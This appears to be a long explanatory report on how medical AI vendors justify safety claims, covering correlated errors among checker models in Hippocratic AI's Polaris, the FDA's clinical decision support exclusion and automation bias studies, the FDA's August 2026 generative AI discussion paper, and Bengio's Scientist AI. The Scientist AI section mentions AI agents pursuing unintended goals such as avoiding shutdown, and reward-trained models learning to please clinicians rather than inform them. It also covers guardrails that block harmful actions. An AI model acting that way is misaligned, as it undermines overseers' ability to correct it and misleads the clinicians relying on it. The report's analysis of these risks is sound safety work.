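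A shared cause can easily have this effect. Suppose 5 out of 9 errors start with a misheard word. A checker that reads the same faulty transcript misses all of these, plus 1 in 10 of the others, so its miss rate is 5/9 + (4/9 × 1/10) = 0.6. Adding more checkers that read the same transcript barely helps:

| Number of checkers | Errors per 1,000 cases if misses are independent | Errors per 1,000 cases with the shared cause |
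|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.6 |

With the shared cause, the rate never falls below about 5.6, even with 30 supervisors. The number of supervisors is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the vendor also shows how often the supervisors fail together.

Engineers have faced this problem since the 1970s in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.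 Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

The programmers had worked separately, but their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and concluded that small differences in working conditions, such as using another programming language, probably wouldn't do much to prevent shared failures. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misrepresented their work, which examined only whether failures are statistically independent.

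A vendor also can't test enough to be certain that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. Joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests, for the same reason that Pieces would have needed 300,000 clean summaries.

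Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

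A checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it. But the 60% figure comes from exam-style questions, while Polaris's supervisors have narrower tasks and can look things up, so it isn't an estimate of how often they miss errors.

### What the models in Polaris share

In 2024, the company trained the main model and the specialists together, in repeated rounds, so that they would cooperate. Mukherjee writes in *Polaris 2.0* that the company also used language models extensively to clean and rewrite its training data. A mistake in the rewriting could have ended up in both the main model and its checkers. The models may also have been built on the same base model. Modular, which supplies software for running AI models, reports that Polaris has used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but doesn't say whether the specialists were built on it too.

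The shared transcript is probably the bigger problem, and the company more or less agrees. Mukherjee and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that many apparent reasoning errors are really input errors, such as a misheard drug or a swapped digit. In late-2025 audits of Polaris's form-filling, 60% of the calls with errors went wrong because of speech recognition or software setup.

Speech recognition has improved since then. Pennic reports that in 2,778 calls that clinicians reviewed, misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, which is still about one in every 500 calls. A supervisor may catch some of these, for example by detecting an implausible dose and having the main model ask again.

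### Results with and without the checkers

Hippocratic AI's 2026 paper gives error rates for the main model alone and for the full Polaris 4 system. This is the most important comparison, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. The last column below divides the full system's error rate by the main model's.

| Task | Main model alone | Full system | Share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
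| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Deciding when to involve a human | 7.4% | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Filling in forms | 15.0% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 7.8% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Recognising medical words | 7.3% | 7.3% | 100% |

If both columns cover the same cases, the supervisors and other checks let through only about 1 in 300 of the main model's medication errors. That would be far better than the checker in the 1-in-10 example, and strong evidence that shared errors are rare in these tasks. The last row is what a shared cause would produce, since supervisors can't improve a transcript they all depend on.

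The columns may not cover the same cases. The paper says the table combines "multiple evaluation regimes" and the clinical error rates come from audits of live calls. The company presumably didn't let the main model phone patients without its supervisors. If it tested the main model on difficult cases and the full system on ordinary calls, the error rate would drop sharply even if the supervisors did nothing.

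Another of the company's figures shows how much the choice of cases matters. Hippocratic AI's product page *Polaris 5.0* gives Polaris 4.0 a score of 87.19% for "Drug Safety", which covers dangerous interactions and wrong doses. That implies an error rate of 12.81%, nearly 1,300 times the 0.01% the paper reports for medications.

Both figures could be right. Suppose one call in 1,000 involves a risky drug situation, and Polaris 4.0 mishandles 12.81% of those. The error rate over all calls is then about 0.013%. But the checkers are there to protect patients in risky situations, and for those patients the chance of an error is about 1 in 8.

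### The case for imperfect checkers

A checker that isn't independent can still be useful. Even one that misses 6 errors in 10 cuts the number that reach patients by 40%. Similarly, N-version programming may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one, according to a University of Washington course slide on Knight and Leveson's work.

Polaris's specialists may also fail differently from the main model, because each has one narrow task and a short prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that keeping track of a long conversation strains the main model's attention and leads to omissions. A specialist may catch these omissions.

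Checks that bring in new information are more convincing still. The medication specialist looks up doses in the health record and in physician-approved tables. After booking an appointment, Polaris can query the scheduling system to confirm that the booking exists, so the check doesn't depend on a language model's assessment. For important form entries, such as medication names, the system repeats the value to the patient and saves it only if the patient confirms it. In Arabic, where ordinary speech recognition often gets more than 30% of medication names wrong, several recognisers vote on the name. They may still get the same word wrong, but they don't all start from one transcript.

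Checkers can also create errors. If a specialist model wrongly reports that a dose is too high, the main model may talk a patient out of the right dose. Suppose the main model errs in 1 case in 100 and the checker misses 1 in 10 of those errors, leaving 1 error per 1,000 cases. If the checker also wrongly flags 2% of good replies, and 1 in 20 of these false alarms turns a good reply into a bad one, that adds about 1 more error per 1,000 cases, which doubles the total.

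Long calls make false alarms hard to avoid. Modular says a Polaris call lasts 40 to 80 turns. If 30 supervisors each checked every turn of a 60-turn call, they would make 1,800 checks, and a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks would mean nearly two false alarms per call. The real number should be lower because not every supervisor runs on every turn.

Hippocratic AI seems to have reduced unnecessary alarms. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that it passed to a human, either immediately or for review within a day, fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. The reported error rate for these decisions also fell, from 0.32% in Polaris 3 to 0.07% in Polaris 4, which suggests that the system wasn't passing on fewer calls because it was missing more emergencies.

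A vendor that claims its models are safe because they check each other should be able to show:

- **The combined error rate with and without the checkers**, on the same cases, with separate results for the dangerous ones.
- **The errors that the main model made and the checkers also missed**, grouped by cause, such as a misheard word or an outdated record.
- **The false alarms**, including how often one turned a correct reply into a wrong one.

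A vendor can replace the models in such a system one at a time, which Mukherjee and colleagues presented as an advantage in 2024. This makes known faults quicker to fix. But a new main model may make mistakes that the old checkers were not trained to catch, so the vendor has to measure again the errors that both the main model and the checkers miss whenever it changes either one.

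## US device law: the claim that a clinician decides

Hippocratic AI relies on language models to check its main model during a call. For software that hospital staff use themselves, vendors can name a human checker instead. They say that the AI only recommends and a clinician decides.

In the United States, the claim that a clinician decides can have legal force. Software that meets the conditions of a 2016 law isn't a medical device, so its maker doesn't need FDA clearance and the FDA doesn't review its tests before hospitals use it. Some of those conditions concern what the product shows the clinician, so a claim about its architecture can determine whether the FDA looks at the product at all.

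### The four criteria

The law is the 21st Century Cures Act. It excludes some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, lists four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
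2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

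The first two criteria are about inputs. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the FDA's examples. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Software that meets the criteria may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. A language model that processes only text can therefore stay outside device law, but the same model falls under it if the vendor lets it process X-rays.

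The third criterion limits the exclusion to software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so UpDoc could not have used the exclusion for its insulin instructions.

The word "intended" matters most in the fourth criterion. The maker has to intend for clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and has to design the product accordingly. It doesn't have to show that clinicians do review it, and it doesn't have to ask the FDA whether the product qualifies. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Katten, tells companies that their software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate.

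### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Katten promises "broader innovation" in its headline, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental".

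The clearest change is for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion because the FDA regarded a single answer as a directive. The FDA still interprets the criterion this way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

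Software of this kind is still legally a device, and the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against it. The agency could reverse that choice without a new law. A vendor that calls such a product "not a medical device" therefore overstates its position.

The new policy also assumes that only one option is appropriate, but the software makes that judgement for each patient, and a language model may name one drug because it has missed another. A doctor who is given a list can at least see that there is a choice.

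Urgency can also make software a device. The FDA doesn't think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical data can escape enforcement, unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that chooses a care pathway for back pain can also escape enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it follows an accident. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device.

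A clinician who has time to review the software's output also needs enough information to do so. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on what data. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the record. Developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design achieves this.

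The FDA explains these conditions partly by automation bias. The agency says this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them (errors of omission), and that it gets worse when they have to act urgently. Its remedy is to give clinicians information and time. It doesn't ask makers of excluded software to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

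Language models make the fourth criterion harder to apply. A model can write a convincing reason for a recommendation even if that reason played no part in producing it, so a clinician could review the explanation carefully without learning anything about the actual basis. The software is more useful if it quotes the guideline and the entries in the patient's record, because the clinician can check whether these support the recommendation however the model produced it.

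Software that writes summaries may not need the exclusion, because the FDA may consider it administrative software, which wouldn't have to meet the four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, but it has also suggested that software that helps with clinical documentation is administrative support. Covington considers it unclear how the FDA views the full range of these tools. Consumer-protection law may therefore be one of the few outside checks on products like the one Pieces sells.

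### One product in two versions

Suppose a company sells software that recommends antibiotics for adults in hospital with pneumonia. It offers two versions, which use the same language model and the same parts of the patient's record and always rank the antibiotics in the same order. (The product is invented, and the last two rows apply the FDA's guidance to it.)

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
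| Recommendation | Three antibiotics, ranked | The same three, in the same order |
| What else the doctor sees | The record entries used, missing data, the guideline passage and the validation results | Nothing |
| When the doctor sees it | On the daily ward round, when a change of drug can wait a few hours | When a patient is deteriorating and needs a dose within minutes |
| Fourth criterion | Met | Not met |
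| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

Either difference would be enough to make version B a device. The FDA gives a similar pair of examples, one for cancer and one for depression. In both, software ranks drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the doctor's. The cancer software isn't a device, because it shows the doctor the full study reports and identifies the closest matches. The depression software does neither, so it is a device.

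The difference can matter to a patient. Suppose the only record of a patient's penicillin allergy is in a scanned letter that the software can't read. Both versions rank a penicillin first, but Version A also displays "allergy status not found", so the doctor is more likely to ask the patient. The law is easier on Version A, which makes some sense because that design gives the doctor a better chance of catching the error.

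But no regulator has to test version A. If the model often ranks the wrong drug first, the FDA might discover this while reviewing version B, whereas a hospital using version A depends on its doctors to notice.

Those doctors may not have the time that the law presumes. If properly checking a recommendation takes four minutes, a doctor with one to check for each of 30 patients on a round would need two hours. The FDA's examples refer to a professional who "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but whether a decision is time-critical depends on its urgency, not on how many patients are waiting. Doctors on a short-staffed ward could therefore use version A much like version B, without any change to the software or its legal status.

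### Do clinicians who can check actually check?

As with Polaris's supervisor models, the clinician's value as a safeguard depends on the share of the AI's errors that the clinician misses. Experiments in which researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice provide some idea of that share.

In an early and often-cited study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

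| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image and could have ignored the suggestion. Even the very experienced ones gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If an AI made 5 errors per 100 cases and clinicians caught them at these rates, the most experienced group would miss about 2.7 of them and the least experienced about 4.0.

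These figures are rough. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not AI with no AI, so the radiologists might have made some of the wrong ratings anyway. The supposed AI was also wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. A good product is wrong much less often, so there are fewer mistakes to catch, but people also have less reason to stay alert.

A language model's written advice can mislead doctors, even though it gives more explanation than a mammogram rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered, while the other received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Average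 diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower.

This trial comes close to testing the premise of the fourth criterion. The doctors had the full details of each case and an average of more than 12 minutes to review it. They had also completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Many still followed wrong advice. But the trial was small, and it used cases on paper, where a mistake would not harm a patient. Doctors on a ward might be more careful, or more rushed.

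The randomised trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) is more favourable to vendors. In it, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases, and those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so they weren't simply copying the answer to save time. However, the doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They should have done better if they had reliably kept its good advice and corrected its bad advice, although the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for a modest improvement over GPT-4 alone.

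In these experiments, clinicians caught some of the AI's errors and missed many others. "A clinician decides" is therefore a substantive safety claim only if the vendor or the hospital has measured how often clinicians catch the product's errors. A vendor can fairly point out that doctors without AI make mistakes too, and that advice which is usually right can improve care even if some errors get through. That is a good argument for buying the product, but it relies on the AI's accuracy and not on the clinician's independent judgement, which is the basis of the legal exclusion.

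### Staying within the criteria by instruction

A vendor might also try to stay outside device law by instructing a language model to give only support that the law doesn't count as a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria, told them to follow them, and asked about preventive care and medical emergencies.

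The models' advice on preventive care stayed within the criteria. In emergencies, both models often gave specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, which is what a device does. Some of this advice, such as calling an ambulance, would have suited any bystander, but some of it required a trained clinician.

These models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions more reliably, but there is still no guarantee that they will. The study also shows how much a product's legal status as a device depends on its intended use. A general chatbot that tells a doctor how to treat a stroke may fall outside device law because its maker doesn't market it for that purpose, while a product sold for stroke treatment would be a device even if it gave the same advice.

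### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The exclusion leaves a product either inside device law or outside it. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that describes a graded way to think about generative AI products that are inside it. The paper has no legal effect. On its web page, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, doesn't propose or implement any policy change, and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

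The FDA's discussion paper also doesn't settle which generative AI products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this first among several open questions. A vendor that can rely on the Cures Act exclusion wouldn't be affected even if the FDA turned every idea in the discussion paper into a rule.

The FDA would place each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four steps on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The further a function is along both axes, the more evidence the FDA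 might expect.

Because the ranking has two axes, a system that acts alone isn't always the riskiest. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only provides information can also rank high. The FDA's examples include advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and on adjusting long-acting insulin, which is the decision UpDoc's software makes.

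The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive. This seems right, because the doctor isn't given the case or the basis for the advice, and has no way to stop the patient from acting on it. The FDA would also look at realistic conversations over several turns, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. It would count errors in both directions, so a chatbot couldn't get a good safety score by sending everyone to the emergency department.

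This is stricter than the January guidance, where several acceptable examples describe output that a clinician "should" review, revise and finalise. That wording helps keep a function outside enforcement, but the product must also meet the other criteria.

### Testing the product instead of the model

The FDA writes that it would evaluate "the final user-facing device" as the company intends to deploy it, not the underlying model alone. A vendor therefore couldn't rely on the medical exam scores of the language model it bought. But the vendor could get credit for safety layers around the model if they improve how the finished product behaves.

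*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised study, shows that people using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of the test scenarios. Members of the public using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without the models. Some users left out important details, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. The models were from 2024, but a newer model's exam score still wouldn't show how its users behave.

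The FDA compares its approach to the way medicine assesses doctors, who don't have to face every possible case before they can practise. The company would first run large numbers of tests on the product without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements for this stage and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. Innolitics lists them with what each would examine:

| Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
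|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Slow escalation, false reassurance, too many or too few referrals |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift over a long chat, needless refusals |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
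| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on users, automation bias |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, literacy, demographic differences |
| Acting as an agent | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, pausing for a human before irreversible steps |

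The second and last elements come closest to testing an architecture claim, because they concern what the product does when pushed beyond its limits. But all ten elements describe observed behaviour, so reviewers would still have to examine the mechanism, as the FDA could with the software file for UpDoc's dosing rules.

Automation bias would also be hard to measure at this stage. Testers can check whether the product's wording discourages people from questioning it, but only people can show how much they over-rely on it. After the benchmarks, the FDA lists five ways to confirm performance in more realistic settings:

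- testing the product on past patient data
- running it silently alongside normal care
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Running the product silently would show how often it errs. It couldn't show how often clinicians notice, because they never see the output.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch measures one version of the product, while monitoring continues through every update. That is an advantage for software that changes often. But monitoring finds errors after they have reached patients, so it is a poor substitute for checking in advance that a claimed limit holds.

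### A confidential file on the underlying model

Device makers often buy their language model from another company and may know little about how it was built. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, through which the model's developer would give the agency information in confidence. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics reports that the file might cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare, and safeguards, along with a commitment to give notice of updates.

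Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The commitment to give notice of updates could help with the version problem seen with both UpDoc and Doctronic. The FDA also asks how device makers can detect changes to the model, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

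Hospitals would benefit only indirectly, because the information would stay between the developer and the FDA. Developers may also see little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful.

### Who should answer for a wrong recommendation

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news item from a society for regulatory professionals.

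Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight.

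The providers' position conflicts with the reasoning behind the decision-support exclusion. A vendor that stays outside device law because clinicians use their own judgement can argue on the same grounds that the clinician is to blame for a bad decision. Providers have good reason to resist this, since they often can't see how a model was trained or how often it fails. But a vendor can't control how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The vendor is probably best placed to measure how often the AI errs, and the hospital to measure how often its staff notice those errors.

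Industry broadly accepts the two axes but wants clearer rules for using them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive. But it wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers might otherwise place similar products differently. It asks the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and not to let the grid become a new classification system. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around them. That concern seems justified, because the Cures Act exclusion already has such a boundary.

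The Chamber also objects to testing general "competency" and would prefer tests of the specific tasks a product performs. This would help in judging architecture claims, because a specific task is easier to connect to an event that the vendor says can't happen.

The Chamber's view of human review is less convincing without data. It wants the consequences axis to account for any human who reviews the output before the clinical action, including that person's qualifications. A reviewer should reduce the risk, but the mammography experiment suggests that even highly qualified reviewers may miss more than half of the errors. A maker that wants credit for a reviewer should therefore have to show how many errors that reviewer catches.

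The comparison with doctors has also led some legal experts to question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states, not the FDA, license doctors, which is why Utah could set the terms for Doctronic's pilot.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented on the August paper. Their priorities are clearer in the more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that in those comments, patients called for stronger reporting after products go on sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Stronger reporting rules for devices would not help a patient harmed by software like version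 A of the antibiotic product, because that software isn't legally a device.

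## Scientist AI: the claim that a system is not an agent

The US exclusion for decision support depends on a clinician standing between the AI and the patient. A vendor can also claim that its AI doesn't act at all because it isn't an agent. The most developed case for building AI this way comes from general AI safety research rather than medicine. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue this approach.

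Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI, which they describe as "trustworthy and safe by design". They mainly fear that people will lose control of very capable AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off. They think such goals can arise when a model learns to imitate people, who have drives of their own, or when training rewards a model for the results of its output. Hospitals have more ordinary worries, but training by reward can cause problems for them too. A model rewarded when clinicians approve of its answers may learn to please them instead of informing them.

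### How Scientist AI would answer a question

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It doesn't bet everything on the best theory. It averages over them:

P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose two theories could explain a patient's symptoms. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 90% chance that an antibiotic will work. The other has a 30% chance of being right and implies a 20% chance that it will work. The system should put the chance that the antibiotic will work at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If its probabilities are well calibrated, about 69% of the statements it rates as 69% likely turn out to be true.

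Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version with three stages:

1. Software relabels the training data. Measurements and proofs go in as facts, but most text goes in as a record that somebody claimed something. "The patient has pneumonia" becomes "Dr Lee wrote on Monday that the patient has pneumonia".
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. A second model, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might account for the records, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. One of these facts must be whether Dr Lee was right.
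3. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It has the Predictor estimate the chance of a specified harm if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. If releasing the answer raises the odds of harm too much, the Scaffold withholds it.

The main protection against agency is consequence invariance, a property of training. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training never favours one version of it over another because of the effects its answers would have. The Predictor may learn that a frightening warning makes patients stop taking a drug, but it gets no reward for frightening them. It is also stateless, meaning that it answers each question without any memory of earlier ones.

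Scientist AI was still a research programme in late 2026. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the relabelling step but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. There is therefore no finished Scientist AI yet for hospitals to buy or outsiders to test.

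### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In simplified terms, let π be the rule that turns a system's inputs into outputs, and m the way those outputs affect some outcome. The system is an agent with respect to that outcome if changing m would change π.

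By this definition, an ordinary score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis isn't an agent. If nurses stop responding to high scores, the outputs affect patients differently, but the score is still the same for the same blood pressure and temperature. If the vendor retrains the score every month to make nurses respond more often, however, the rule for calculating it changes when the nurses' behaviour changes, so the score and its training process together count as an agent. Whether a system is an agent can therefore depend on whether the process that produced it is counted as part of the system.

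The Predictor is designed not to be an agent in this sense, because its training ignores the effects of its answers. The guardrail's output does depend on those effects. If a particular answer stopped being dangerous, the guardrail would start to release it. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They defend it by arguing that people choose the harm to avoid and write it into code that others can audit.

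Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat agency as a profile with four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without human direction.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its surroundings.
- **Goal complexity** is how complicated the goals it can pursue are, including goals that it must break into steps.
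- **Generality** is the range of tasks and settings it can handle.

LawZero has its own list of what makes a system an agent, which is affordances (the actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It aims to limit the first two while increasing the third. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has "zero affordances". But many people with the syndrome communicate by moving their eyes, and others act on what they say. People can act on what a chatbot without tools says in much the same way, and the 2025 paper concedes that even an AI in a sealed computer can affect the world through its operators.

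The causal definition is better for finding out why a system behaves as it does, and the four dimensions for describing what it can do. A hospital can usually observe autonomy and efficacy, but it can't easily find out whether a model has goals, because that may require access to the training process.

The label "agent" isn't much help, because researchers use it inconsistently, as Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI in medicine*. When selecting 557 studies for their review, they therefore looked for mechanisms such as planning, tool use, memory and feedback, whether or not a study used the term. Hospitals can look for the same mechanisms when a vendor says that its product is not an agent.

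### No goals, no tools, no actions

"Our system is not an agent" can mean any of three things, and each can be true when the others are false.

| Claim | What it describes | How it can be true while the AI still contributes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no goals | How the developer trained the model | Other software acts on the model's predictions |
| The product has no tools | What the vendor's software can reach | The hospital connects the output to its own software |
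| The deployment takes no actions | Everything that happens after an output, unless a person steps in | A person follows a wrong answer |

LawZero's research is mostly about goals, but the easiest claim for a vendor to prove is that its product has no tools, since that depends on its own code. Only the hospital can confirm that the deployment takes no actions, because the hospital or its records supplier may have written the software that uses the output.

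*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes agency as a feature of the whole architecture. In a typical agent, a model proposes a step, other software checks and carries it out, the result goes into memory, and the model proposes the next step. The tools and memory are outside the model, which produces only text, as Doctronic's chatbot does. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its model has no tools while selling it as part of an agent.

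### From "not an agent" to "safe"

An argument from "not an agent" to "safe" needs at least four premises:

1. Training gives the model no goals of its own.
2. A model without goals won't produce a coordinated pattern of errors that leads to serious harm.
3. Nothing around the model turns its answers into harmful actions.
4. Honest mistakes, and people's responses to them, don't cause serious harm.

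Bengio and colleagues argue for the first two premises. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls their work a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It also says the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. A vendor that cites this research to show that its product is safe would be relying on the last two premises without support from the paper.

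#### Could training produce a dangerous Predictor by accident?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their central theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors are grouped by their training error, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

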